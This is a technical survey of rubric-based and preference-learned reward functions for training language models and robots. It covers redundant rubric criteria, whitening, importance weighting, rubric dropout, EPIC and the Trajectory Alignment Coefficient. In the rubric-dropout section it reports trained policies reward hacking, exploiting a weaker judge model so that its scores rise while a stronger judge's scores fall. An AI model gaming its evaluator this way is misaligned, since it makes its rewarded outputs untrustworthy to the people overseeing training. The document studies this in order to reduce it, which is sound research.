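In the usual setup, a language model called the judge reads a response and marks each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

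reward = (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K),

where s is the judge's mark and w is the weight. Training often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several responses to the same prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. A criterion that every response in the group meets doesn't affect this comparison.

Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day, and the rubric has five criteria of equal weight.

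| Criterion | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. States the correct daily maximum | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Warns that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Advises the reader to ask a doctor if unsure | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Recommends consulting a health professional when in doubt | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Tells the reader to seek medical advice about any uncertainty | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | 0.4 | 0.6 |

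Response B gets the dose wrong but scores higher because the last three criteria state the same requirement in different words. If the rubric listed that requirement once, A would score 0.67 and B 0.33. The repetition also reduces the weight of every other criterion, so the correct dose makes up a fifth of the reward instead of a third.

A larger weight on the first criterion would let A win only if it exceeded 2, or 3 if A also left out the warning about cold remedies. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses weights from 1 to 3, so on that scale a correct dose could at best tie with three minor rewordings.

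Most rubric weights aren't learned from human comparisons. An expert or a language model assigns them, or every criterion gets the same weight. Each rewording of a quality therefore gets its own full weight, and the rubric counts that quality more than once. This double counting is a different problem from the uncertainty that correlated terms cause in a fit, and more human comparisons wouldn't solve it.

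Published training data contain this kind of repetition. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a 16-item rubric for a question about the age range in which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. Three criteria require the response to explain that the injury becomes rare in older children, and one of them also requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit". Two more require a brief answer that keeps to the age range.

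### Filtering and whitening

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, try to control overlap both when a language model writes the criteria and when it weights them. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the sample responses meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower ones.
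3. Two filters remove unsuitable criteria. One removes those that favour a weak model's response over a strong model's. The other asks a language model whether a new criterion has the same intent as an existing one, is a broader or narrower version of it, or shares at least 70% of its meaning.
4. When the filters have rejected 15 proposals, the process stops and the remaining criteria get their weights.

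On average, this expands a rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The second step can cause the attribute-splitting effect by itself, since two narrow criteria count twice as much as the broad one they came from if each has the same weight it had. So the weights matter even if the filter catches every duplicate.

Shen and colleagues justify the design with a bound on how often the rubric picks the wrong response from a pair. If the errors vary in the same way whichever response is better, the bound is

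P(wrong) ≤ exp(−(w·μ)² / (2 wᵀΣw)).

Here μ lists each criterion's edge, which is how strongly its verdicts favour the better response on average. The matrix Σ contains the variances and covariances of the criteria's errors. The bound assumes that every criterion has a positive edge and that extreme errors are rare.

Repeating a criterion can lower the ratio (w·μ)²/(wᵀΣw). If all criteria have the same edge μ and their errors have a variance of 1, three independent criteria with equal weights give a ratio of 3μ². Suppose one of the three appears three times, as in the paracetamol rubric, and the judge makes the same errors on every copy. The numerator becomes 25μ² and the denominator 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, so the ratio falls to about 2.3μ². The five-item rubric contains the same information as the three-item one but has a weaker guarantee.

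The weights that minimise the bound are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, but nobody knows the edges without labelled comparisons. Shen and colleagues instead use

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) **1**,

where **1** is a list of ones. They call these whitened uniform weights. Whitening transforms the criteria so that they're uncorrelated and have equal variance, and each transformed criterion then gets the same weight.

This formula discounts copies without reducing them to a single vote. Take k criteria that each have a variance of 1, correlate with one another at ρ and don't correlate with the rest. Every row of their part of Σ adds up to 1 + (k − 1)ρ, so multiplying it by a list of ones scales the list by that number. Its inverse square root then gives each criterion a weight of

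1 / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If the k features are exact copies, ρ = 1 and Σ has no inverse. As ρ approaches 1, though, each weight approaches 1/√k, so their total approaches √k, and the shared quality is in effect counted √k times. With the full inverse, Σ⁻¹**1**, each weight would approach 1/k, and the quality would be counted once.

In the paracetamol example, suppose the three distinct requirements are uncorrelated and vary equally across the sample responses. The table gives the points each response earns before dividing by the total weight.

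| Weights | Three copies together | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Whitened, Σ^(−1/2)**1** | 1.73 | 2 | 1.73 |
| Full inverse, Σ⁻¹**1** | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Whitening puts A ahead, but only just. With five copies instead of three, B would have 2.24 points and win again.

The square root comes from an assumption about the unknown edges. Shen and colleagues show that their weights are the best choice in the worst case if, after whitening, every criterion is equally likely to be informative. Equal edges after whitening would mean that, before whitening, a criterion with k copies has √k times the edge of one that appears once. Using the formula therefore amounts to assuming that repetition is a sign that a criterion is informative.

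Because Σ contains variances as well as correlations, a criterion also gets more weight when most responses score the same on it. A criterion that nine in ten sample responses meet has a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for one that half of them meet. If neither correlates with any other criterion, the first gets 1.67 times the weight of the second.

Estimating Σ causes two further problems. The bound concerns correlations between errors, but unlabelled responses only show correlations between verdicts. Two criteria may agree because one repeats the other or because good responses tend to satisfy both, and whitening discounts them in either case. There may also be too little data. Eight sample responses can't determine an invertible matrix for 20 criteria, so an estimate from those alone would need adjustment before it could be used for whitening.

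### How much of the gain comes from controlling overlap?

Shen and colleagues tested their rubrics on two sets of response pairs. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, each with one correct answer and one that contains a subtle error. The other set, PPE, contains about 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena. The table gives the percentage of pairs that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B judged correctly.

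| Method | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Rubric written after seeing sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined rubric, uniform weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Refined rubric, weights from a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
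| Refined rubric, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

The naive rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%, and the refined ones with whitened weights raised it to 73.3%. Most of that 30-point difference is unrelated to redundancy, since showing the model sample responses before it writes the rubric adds 24 points without any filter. Refining the rubric adds another 3, but this step combines splitting broad criteria with both filters. Shen and colleagues didn't test the method without the redundancy filter, so that filter's contribution is unknown.

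Accuracy also depended on which models wrote the sample responses. The 73.3% result used samples from GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and accuracy fell to 62.3% with GPT-4o's samples alone. JudgeBench questions have right answers, so a rubric based on a stronger model's responses may simply give the judge some of those answers.

Only the comparison between uniform and whitened weights comes close to isolating the effect of overlap. Whitening added 3.3 points to GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, or about 12 of the 350 pairs, and between 2.5 and 3.7 points in the other three tests. The gain on PPE is harder to attribute to chance because that test is much larger. When Shen and colleagues let the process run until 20 rejections instead of 15, accuracy fell to 66.3% with uniform weights but stayed at 73.1% with whitened weights. We would expect this if the extra criteria mostly repeated earlier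 ones.

Ties could explain part of the gain in accuracy. With uniform weights, two responses tie whenever they meet the same number of criteria, while whitened weights almost always separate them. Shen and colleagues define a preference as a strictly higher score. If they counted ties as errors, uneven weights would raise accuracy just by breaking ties. If one pair in ten tied and the new weights got half of these right, accuracy would rise by 5 percentage points. Ties might also explain why the naive rubrics did worse than chance.

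The filter also misses some overlap. In one of the paper's prompts, the user asks for the shortest possible sales email for a service that speeds up online shops. The refined rubric has 30 criteria, two of which reward mentioning that faster sites rank higher in search engines. Only one concerns brevity. Most of the others reward adding something, such as a case study, statistics or a metaphor, so a response that follows the user's main instruction would score badly.

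Shen and colleagues also report that rewards rose by up to 160% when they trained a policy on their rubrics, compared with 10–20% for earlier methods. Each method's reward comes from its own rubrics, so these increases don't show which policy produced better responses. On BiGGen Bench, a separate test of general abilities, policies trained with whitened weights scored 82.8% and 71.1%, and those trained with uniform weights scored 81.3% and 68.6%.

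### Weighting criteria by importance

A rubric's author could also identify the essential criteria and raise their weights. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) do this by having a language model compare the criteria in pairs. The model sees each pair in both orders, and its answer counts only if it picks the same criterion as more important both times. That criterion should then get α times the weight of the other, where α is a fixed number above 1. If the model's answers contradict each other too often across pairs, it compares them again. The final weights are the principal eigenvector of a matrix of these ratios, which gives the weights that best reproduce all the comparisons.

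Their experiments are also an independent test of whitening. Every method used the same rubrics and judge verdicts, so only the weights differed. A tie earned half credit.

| Benchmark | Uniform | Whitened | Importance comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
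| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

Whitening improved on uniform weights in all six tests, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. The gain on JudgeBench was 1 point, compared with the 3.3 that Shen and colleagues found. The different rubrics and judge may explain the gap, but ties could also have inflated the earlier gain.

Importance comparisons did better still, but Yang, Pan and colleagues chose α and the threshold for repeating comparisons separately for each benchmark, which may have favoured their method. They also trained three policies and scored each on five measures. Whitened weights beat uniform weights in 13 of the 15 results, and importance weights beat whitened weights in all 15.

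Overlap is one of the reasons Yang, Pan and colleagues give for abandoning uniform weights, but their method doesn't remove double counting. If the model answers that neither of two criteria is more important, they get a ratio of 1, whether the reason is that they overlap or that they matter equally. Three copies of a requirement therefore still count three times. In the paracetamol example, the model would presumably rank the correct dose above the other four criteria and treat those four as equally important. With α = 2, both responses would earn 3 points. With α = 3, A would win by 4 to 3, but only because the dose counts for more.

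Whitening, by contrast, reduces the influence of copies but ignores how much a criterion matters. The two methods could be combined, but neither paper tests that. Importance comparisons also take more computation. A rubric with 30 criteria requires asking the model 870 questions, and the average prompt used 40,000 to 186,000 input tokens, depending on the benchmark.

### Dropping criteria at random during training

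Training a policy on the same rubric for hundreds of steps can lead to reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* measures this with two judges. GPT-4o mini supplies the training reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both grade the policy's responses to prompts from a different dataset. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so it is used only for these checks.

Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using rubrics that averaged 27 to 30 criteria. For the largest model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score rose to a peak of 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. The widening gap suggests that the policy was learning to exploit the weaker judge, because the gap would have stayed constant if one judge were just consistently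 stricter. However, the stronger judge could also have become less accurate as the responses changed.

To counter this, they remove a random fraction f of the criteria from the reward at each step, always keeping at least three. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same subset, so their scores stay comparable. No single criterion is then guaranteed to contribute to the policy's reward at every step.

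Random removal works poorly when criteria repeat one another. If r criteria express the same requirement and each is removed independently with probability f, the requirement disappears only with probability f^r. For three copies and f = 0.5, that is 12.5%, so at least one copy still rewards the behaviour in the other 87.5% of steps. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore group criteria with similar wording into blocks and remove or keep each block as a whole, which in this example raises the probability of removing the requirement to 50%.

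The table shows the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600. The last column is the difference between removing blocks and removing single criteria, both at about 50%.

| Model and topic | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Extra gain from blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | +0.8 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | +1.5 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | +2.8 |
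| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | +1.8 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | +1.9 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | +2.2 |

Block removal scored higher than independent removal in all six comparisons, but each comparison used one training run per method. Only the 4B medical setting had a second run of each method. The +2.8 there comes from the later pair of runs, in which block removal scored 25.9 and independent removal 23.1. In the earlier pair, independent removal scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1. Averaged over both pairs, block removal's advantage is about 0.9 points.

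The two independent runs differ by 3.1 points, which is more than any gain from blocks. The later run also scored no better than training without dropout, so even the basic effect is uncertain in that setting. The agreement across six settings is still some evidence for blocks, but the size of their effect is poorly known.

In a separate measurement on eight science prompts, removing half the criteria independently eliminated only about 20% of the variation in reward, because the remaining criteria largely agreed with the missing ones. Yang, Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly each missing criterion's verdicts correlated with those of its closest surviving match. Among criteria on which responses differed, this correlation averaged 41% with independent removal and 7% with blocks. The 7% is a best case, because they built the blocks for this test from the verdicts themselves, while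 the blocks used in training came from similar wording, which is a less reliable guide.

Neither form of removal corrects the double count. Suppose we applied 50% removal to the paracetamol rubric, without the rule that three criteria must remain. Response B always beats A under the full rubric. With independent removal, B wins in 50% of steps and A in 19%, with the rest tied. With block removal, B still wins in 50%, but A wins in 37.5%. The policy therefore gets the right signal, a win for A, twice as often with block removal as with independent removal, but it still learns from the wrong signal more often.

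Dropout also had little effect on the best score a policy reached during training. For the 8B model on science questions, the peak was 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with half the criteria removed, both well above the later average of 57.4%. Stopping near the peak would have helped more than dropout did, for anyone who could afford to run the stronger judge often enough to detect the peak.

Yang, Guo and colleagues compared dropout with POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses to a prompt differ most. On medical questions, POW3R scored 27.0%, below the 28.2% for ordinary training. They suggest that POW3R concentrates the reward on the criteria the policy is already learning to exploit. Their version left out two parts of the published method, including one that balances weights within categories, so the result may not apply to the full method.

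### When repetition helps

Fu and colleagues deliberately leave most overlap in place. They ask a language model to write criteria from the viewpoint of five roles, including a user, a subject expert and a teacher. They pool the lists and delete a criterion only if its text exactly matches an earlier one. This rule would leave all three rewordings in the paracetamol rubric.

They give two reasons for not merging similar criteria. First, a language model that merges them has to decide what counts as similar, which can introduce biases. Second, if several roles independently ask for the same thing, their agreement may be a sign that it matters, and merging would erase that sign. The second reason resembles the assumption behind whitening. But the five roles are one model with different instructions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people would be.

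Fu and colleagues had a language model merge overlapping criteria and remove conflicting ones. Accuracy fell by 5 to 15 points on RewardBench 2 and by 8 to 14.6 points on JudgeBench. This doesn't show that the repetition itself was useful, because the model may have deleted criteria that only seemed to conflict, or lost details when it merged others. A shorter rubric also produces more ties, and RewardBench 2 counts a judgement as correct only if every good answer outscores every bad one.

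Repetition did better in another of their experiments. They had a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, write a rubric from a single general viewpoint five times and pooled the results. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 43.9% on RewardBench 2 and from 40.9% to 45.1% on JudgeBench. Five attempts at the same task probably repeat a lot, though they also add some new criteria and break some ties. Using five roles instead raised accuracy to 51.2% and 55.1%, so new viewpoints seem to have helped more than repeated attempts from the same one.

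Repetition can help because judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge marks a requirement correctly 80% of the time. If it checks three wordings and its errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If it makes the same mistake on all three, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. The formula that Shen and colleagues give for criteria with equal edges, variances and weights covers the cases in between. When the errors correlate at ρ, m criteria are worth

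m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three checks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5, and no number of further checks could be worth more than 2.

A designer can get this benefit without double counting by dividing one weight among the repeated checks. In the paracetamol rubric, each rewording would get a third of a point. An occasional error would then take away only part of the point, and advice to see a doctor would never count for more than one criterion.

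Averaging across wordings doesn't help if the judge's errors all go in the same direction. After 600 steps of ordinary training on medical questions, the 8B model's responses met 88% of the criteria according to the weaker judge but only 49% according to the stronger one. The weaker judge wrongly accepted 41.5% of the criteria and wrongly rejected 2.5%. A policy that has learned to make this judge wrongly accept a criterion under one wording will probably do the same under the other two.

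## How can overlap be detected and corrected?

Anyone who reads a rubric closely can spot a repeated criterion. Overlap between measured terms is harder to see, because two quantities with different names may change together in nearly every comparison. A few calculations on the existing comparisons can reveal this overlap, but finding out whether the learned reward will mislead a policy usually requires new human judgements.

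### Tests on the existing comparisons

A designer should calculate correlations from the feature differences, because the fit uses no other information about the options. Correlations between the raw terms can be higher or lower than those between the differences. Suppose travel time and fuel use both increase with route length and are otherwise unrelated. If route length accounts for 90% of the variance in each, they correlate at 0.9 across all drives. But if people always compare two drives on the same route, the effect of route length cancels and the differences are uncorrelated. Two yes-or-no terms may also be unrelated across all drives, yet have perfectly correlated differences if a researcher keeps only the pairs in which one drive satisfies both terms and the other satisfies neither.

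With more than two terms, the variance inflation factor is a better guide than pairwise correlations. To calculate it for a term, the designer regresses that term's differences on the differences in all the other terms, using least squares without an intercept. The factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the term's squared differences that the regression explains. In the earlier example of repair cost, harm and their total, the factor is infinite, although no two terms correlate above 0.71.

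A low variance inflation factor doesn't rule out double counting. In the least-squares version of the two-crash example, terms D and R correlate at 0.5, which gives a factor of only 1.33, but the fitted reward still gives repairs twice as much weight as harm to others. Finding this problem requires checking what each term includes.

Refitting on resampled comparisons shows how stable the weights are. The designer draws a sample the same size as the original data, with replacement, and refits the weights, repeating this several hundred times. In the lane-and-kerb example, the original fit gave the kerb term a weight of −0.12, based on a 7–3 split in the ten pairs that separated the terms. About a third of the refits would give it a positive weight. The sum of the two weights, however, would stay between roughly 0.4 and 0.8 in 95% of the refits, and this combination of an unstable sign and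 a stable sum is typical of nearly redundant terms.

Weights can be consistent across refits and still be wrong. When the reward had no term for passenger comfort, the weight on the kerb term was −0.08, and with enough comparisons almost every refit would give the same wrong sign. A penalty on large weights also makes refits agree with one another, whether or not the weights are correct.

The designer can also replace two terms with their sum and fit a single weight. In the lane-and-kerb data, separate weights raise the log-likelihood by 0.82. Twice this figure is 1.6, well below the 3.8 that the likelihood-ratio test requires at the 5% level, so the data don't justify separate weights. But ten pairs are too few to rule out a large difference between the weights, so the terms may not be interchangeable. Merging also doesn't reveal the double count in D and R, because they get equal weights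 anyway.

### Comparisons of what the policy does

All these tests use situations that people have already compared. To test the learned reward in other situations, the designer can train a policy on it, pair that policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, and ask people which trajectory in each pair is better. This extends the preference-ordering check that Knox and colleagues apply to hand-made trajectories. If people agree with the learned reward on all of 60 such pairs, it probably mismatches their preferences on fewer than 5% of pairs of that kind.

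Watching the trained policy without comparing alternatives is less informative. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The policy correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

### EPIC and its blind spots

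To avoid training a policy for every test, Gleave and colleagues propose EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the distance between reward functions that Tien and colleagues used in their robot experiments. One difference it ignores, because it can't change which policy is best, is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′. Here Φ is any score for states, and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. EPIC removes this shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

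R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2),

which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

The result depends on the coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze where a point must go around a wall to reach a goal. Their Mirage reward matches the true reward except near a distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

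| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, expert behaviour | Distance, mixture | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the true reward gets −5.2. On random or expert behaviour alone, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than the learned reward does, because neither kind of behaviour often reaches the distant spot. Mirage's flaw shows up only when the comparison uses a mixture of the two.

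Tien and colleagues found a similar reversal in the feeding task. On the training trajectories, a reward fitted to noisy answers was closer to the true reward than one fitted to error-free answers (an EPIC distance of 0.136 against 0.165). On the states that policies reached, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). EPIC did detect the fault in the reward that had no inputs describing the food. Even on the training trajectories, that reward's distance was 0.684, compared with 0.165 for a reward with all the inputs.

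Gleave and colleagues prove that the true reward lost by following the wrong reward function is at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward, and K is large if the best policies often visit transitions that the coverage distribution rarely includes. There is no matching lower limit. If actions had no effect, for example, every policy would do equally well whatever the reward.

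Two later papers identify further weaknesses in EPIC. *STARC* (2023) proves that for any measure built like EPIC, a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. The bound above doesn't contradict this, because ‖R‖ can be large even when that gap is small. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the random states in the adjustment step can produce transitions unlike any in a learned reward's training data, where its values are inaccurate.

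The greater practical difficulty is that EPIC requires the true reward, which is known only in a simulator. Gleave and colleagues suggest substituting a reward fitted to a much larger human dataset, or comparing several learned rewards and trusting the largest group that agrees. When terms overlap, such agreement is weak evidence because every reward in the group may have been fitted to comparisons with the same correlation between terms.

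### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure that uses human rankings instead of a true reward. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P counts the pairs that people and the reward function rank the same way, Q counts those they rank in opposite ways, X counts pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y counts pairs that tie only for people. It is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

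In the driving example, a successful trip scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise averages 4, so the reward function ranks it above the parked car. People would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs these four options form, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Both measures can miss a wrong division of weight. For example, the earlier reward puts 0.6 on a report's accuracy and 0.4 on its number of references, when people care only about accuracy. The values below assume that the terms are normally distributed and that each report counts as a single decision.

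| Correlation between the terms in the test set | EPIC distance | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

The reward function is the same in both rows, but the error is obvious only when the test set includes accurate reports with few references and inaccurate ones with many. Muslimani and colleagues recommend testing on varied trajectories, which they produce by partly training policies on different reward functions. In their small grid world, 12 varied trajectories gave coefficients that closely tracked those from 1,200, though a task with more terms may need more than 12. For overlapping terms, a designer could train one policy with all the shared weight on the first term and another with all of it on the second.

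The coefficient also doesn't measure how bad each mistake is. Misranking two nearly equal drives lowers it as much as ranking a fatal drive above a safe one. It also doesn't show which reward term caused the error.

In a study, 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners picked the reward function that trained the better policy 93% of the time when they saw the coefficient, and 65% of the time when they saw only the functions. The researchers supplied the ranking of trajectories, using the task's own performance measure, so the study did not measure the effort of producing a ranking.

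Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting all eight reward weights for a simulated moon landing. The six who saw the coefficient produced policies that landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The researchers report this difference as significant, but the standard errors are 18 and 20 points. Those who saw the coefficient still changed the weights an average of 44 times.

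The 2026 paper therefore also fits rewards automatically, using a smooth version of the coefficient as the training objective. If the answers contain no errors, then in the limit where the smooth version matches the coefficient exactly, all reward functions that rank every compared pair correctly score equally well on this objective. This is sensible for ranking, but it still doesn't determine how weight should be divided between overlapping terms.

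### Changing the terms

Redefining the terms is the only remedy that removes double counting at its source, but the designer has to know what the terms share and measure that part separately. Deleting a term is easier but loses whatever only that term measured. In the two-crash example, deleting R puts the crashes in the right order, but a policy could then wear out the car without penalty. Deleting D would leave harm to others out of the reward.

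Some designers instead subtract the predictable part of one term from it. If x₁ and x₂ are standardised and correlate at 0.95, they replace x₂ with x₂ − 0.95x₁, which is uncorrelated with x₁. The reward can then be written as

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + 0.95w₂)x₁ + w₂(x₂ − 0.95x₁).

Without a penalty, the fit gives the same reward as before. The weight on x₁ now looks precise because it includes the credit that the two terms share, but w₂ is exactly as uncertain as it was. If the designer then drops the second term, x₁ keeps all the shared credit. Subtracting verbosity from a quality score relies on a similar assumption.

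### Comparisons that separate the terms

When terms are distinct but correlated, the most direct remedy is to collect comparisons that separate them. Suppose 20% of the comparisons have uncorrelated differences, with the same variance as the rest. The overall correlation is then 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the variance inflation factor falls from 10.3 to about 2.4. Reaching the same precision with only the old kind of comparison would take more than four times as many.

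Pairs where one term favors one response and the second term favors the other are even more useful. The table shows the variance inflation factor for each weight when the new pairs replace some of the old ones.

| Share of new pairs | New pairs uncorrelated | New pairs correlated at −0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Such pairs may be hard to produce because they may require a robot to behave in ways that no existing policy does. People may also find the options hard to judge because each is better in a different respect.

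Active query selection automates the choice of pairs by keeping a range of plausible weights and searching for a pair on which their predictions differ. In the lane-and-kerb example, suppose both 0.72 and −0.12 and 0.3 and 0.3 are plausible sets of weights. When one drive satisfies both terms and the other satisfies neither, both sets give the better drive a 65% chance of being preferred, so the answer doesn't help distinguish them. When the terms conflict, the first set gives the drive that stayed in lane a 70% chance and the second gives it 50%.

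A common way to score a question is by its information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. The conflicting pair has an information gain of about 0.03 bits, and settling which of two equally likely sets of weights is right takes 1 bit, so the computer has to ask dozens of questions like this one. A related method, volume removal, chooses questions whose answers would eliminate as many of the remaining possible weights as possible.

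The evidence that these methods work when features are strongly correlated is weak. Chen and colleagues tested both in the grid worlds where calm water or a fixed position misleadingly predicts success. Choosing pairs by information gain gave a lower average return than choosing them at random in four of the six tasks. Volume removal did better than random choice in five, but usually by margins too small to distinguish from chance with five runs per task. Volume removal was designed for linear rewards, and Chen and colleagues used neural networks, whose uncertainty is harder to estimate. All the methods were also limited to comparing behaviour that had already been recorded.

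### Asking which features mattered

A person can also help divide the weight by naming the features behind a choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), people choose between two options, say which option is better on each feature, and describe the features that mattered. The method assumes that any feature they leave out was irrelevant to that choice, so it creates new training comparisons by swapping the values of the omitted features between the options and keeping the person's answer. In the robot experiments, by contrast, the stated reasons shape a network's internal representation.

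Suppose someone prefers a mushroom with feature values (0, 1) to one with (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature. The method swaps the values of the second feature and adds a comparison in which the person prefers (0, 2) to (10, 1). If the person left out five features, it can add 31 comparisons, one for each combination of swaps.

The swap turns a feature difference of (ψ₁, ψ₂) into (ψ₁, −ψ₂). If people mention only the first feature every time, each comparison and its swapped copy cancel any correlation between the two features, and the best-fitting weight on the second is exactly zero. That weight is correct if people don't care about the second feature, but biased if they care about both and mention only the more noticeable one. The extra comparisons also make the fit look more certain than it should, because each group of them comes from a single human answer.

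Peng and colleagues tested the method on mushrooms with six features and flights with eight. In simulation, it needed fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning, especially when only one feature affected the reward. It also did better when real people wrote descriptions of flights and GPT-4 converted them into lists of relevant features. Neither test deliberately included correlated features, so the results are better evidence that the method learns faster than that it divides weight correctly between overlapping terms.

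They then asked 36 people to judge mushrooms, in three groups of 12. The full method again learned more accurate rewards. People who answered questions about each feature took significantly longer than those who only made choices but, oddly, people who also described the important features did not. With only 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in effort. Participants were also given the reward functions to apply, so they knew exactly which features mattered, whereas people with their own preferences may not.

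The method works only if each feature can be swapped without changing the others. Swapping the D values of two crashes also changes repair cost, harm or both. Peng and colleagues point out that text has a similar problem, because it is difficult to change only a response's toxicity.

### Grouped penalties and principal components

If collecting better comparisons is impractical, the designer can change how the fit handles the overlap. A grouped penalty treats related terms as a unit. For a group of k terms, the usual version is

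λ × √k × √(w₁² + … + w_k²).

If k terms are exact copies that share a total weight of W, each gets W/k and the penalty is λW regardless of k, so duplicates lose the advantage they have under an ordinary squared penalty. However, the designer has to know which terms belong together, and the penalty splits the weight evenly between copies regardless of what people care about.

Principal component analysis replaces correlated terms with uncorrelated combinations. For two standardised terms with a correlation of 0.95, the combinations are proportional to the sum x₁ + x₂, which contains 97.5% of the variance, and the difference x₁ − x₂, which contains the other 2.5%. Dropping the difference leaves one well-determined weight on the sum, so both terms get equal weights.

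In the lane-and-kerb example, this gives both terms 0.3, which is correct. In the report example, it gives accuracy and references 0.5 each, which is worse than the original 0.6 and 0.4 because a unit of effort on references would now earn 1.0 instead of 0.8. The correlation is 0.95 in both examples, so it does not distinguish the two cases.

Neither technique can supply information that the comparisons lack, so the designer's rule determines how weight is divided among the overlapping terms, as it does with any penalty. Whitening and block dropout for rubrics have the same limitation. The rule can still be worth having because it prevents extreme weights and keeps predictions stable on familiar pairs. But if a policy produces outputs in which the terms no longer vary together, it will be acting on the designer's assumption about how to divide the weight.

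### Acting cautiously on uncertain weights

A designer can also accept that the weights are uncertain and train a policy that allows for that uncertainty. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats a hand-written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, and infers which true rewards would explain that choice. If x₁ and x₂ always rose together in those situations, any division of weight between them would have produced the same behaviour, so all the divisions remain plausible. When the robot meets a new situation where x₁ and x₂ no longer rise together, it can plan for the worst case among those divisions. The inference is less reliable if the original reward already produced bad behaviour.

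A pessimistic policy applies the same caution to weights fitted from comparisons. It scores each option by the lowest reward that any plausible set of weights would give. If the plausible weights lie within a distance r of the fitted ones, using the norm from the earlier error bound, an option that changes the terms by φ has a lowest reward of

ŵ·φ − r√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ).

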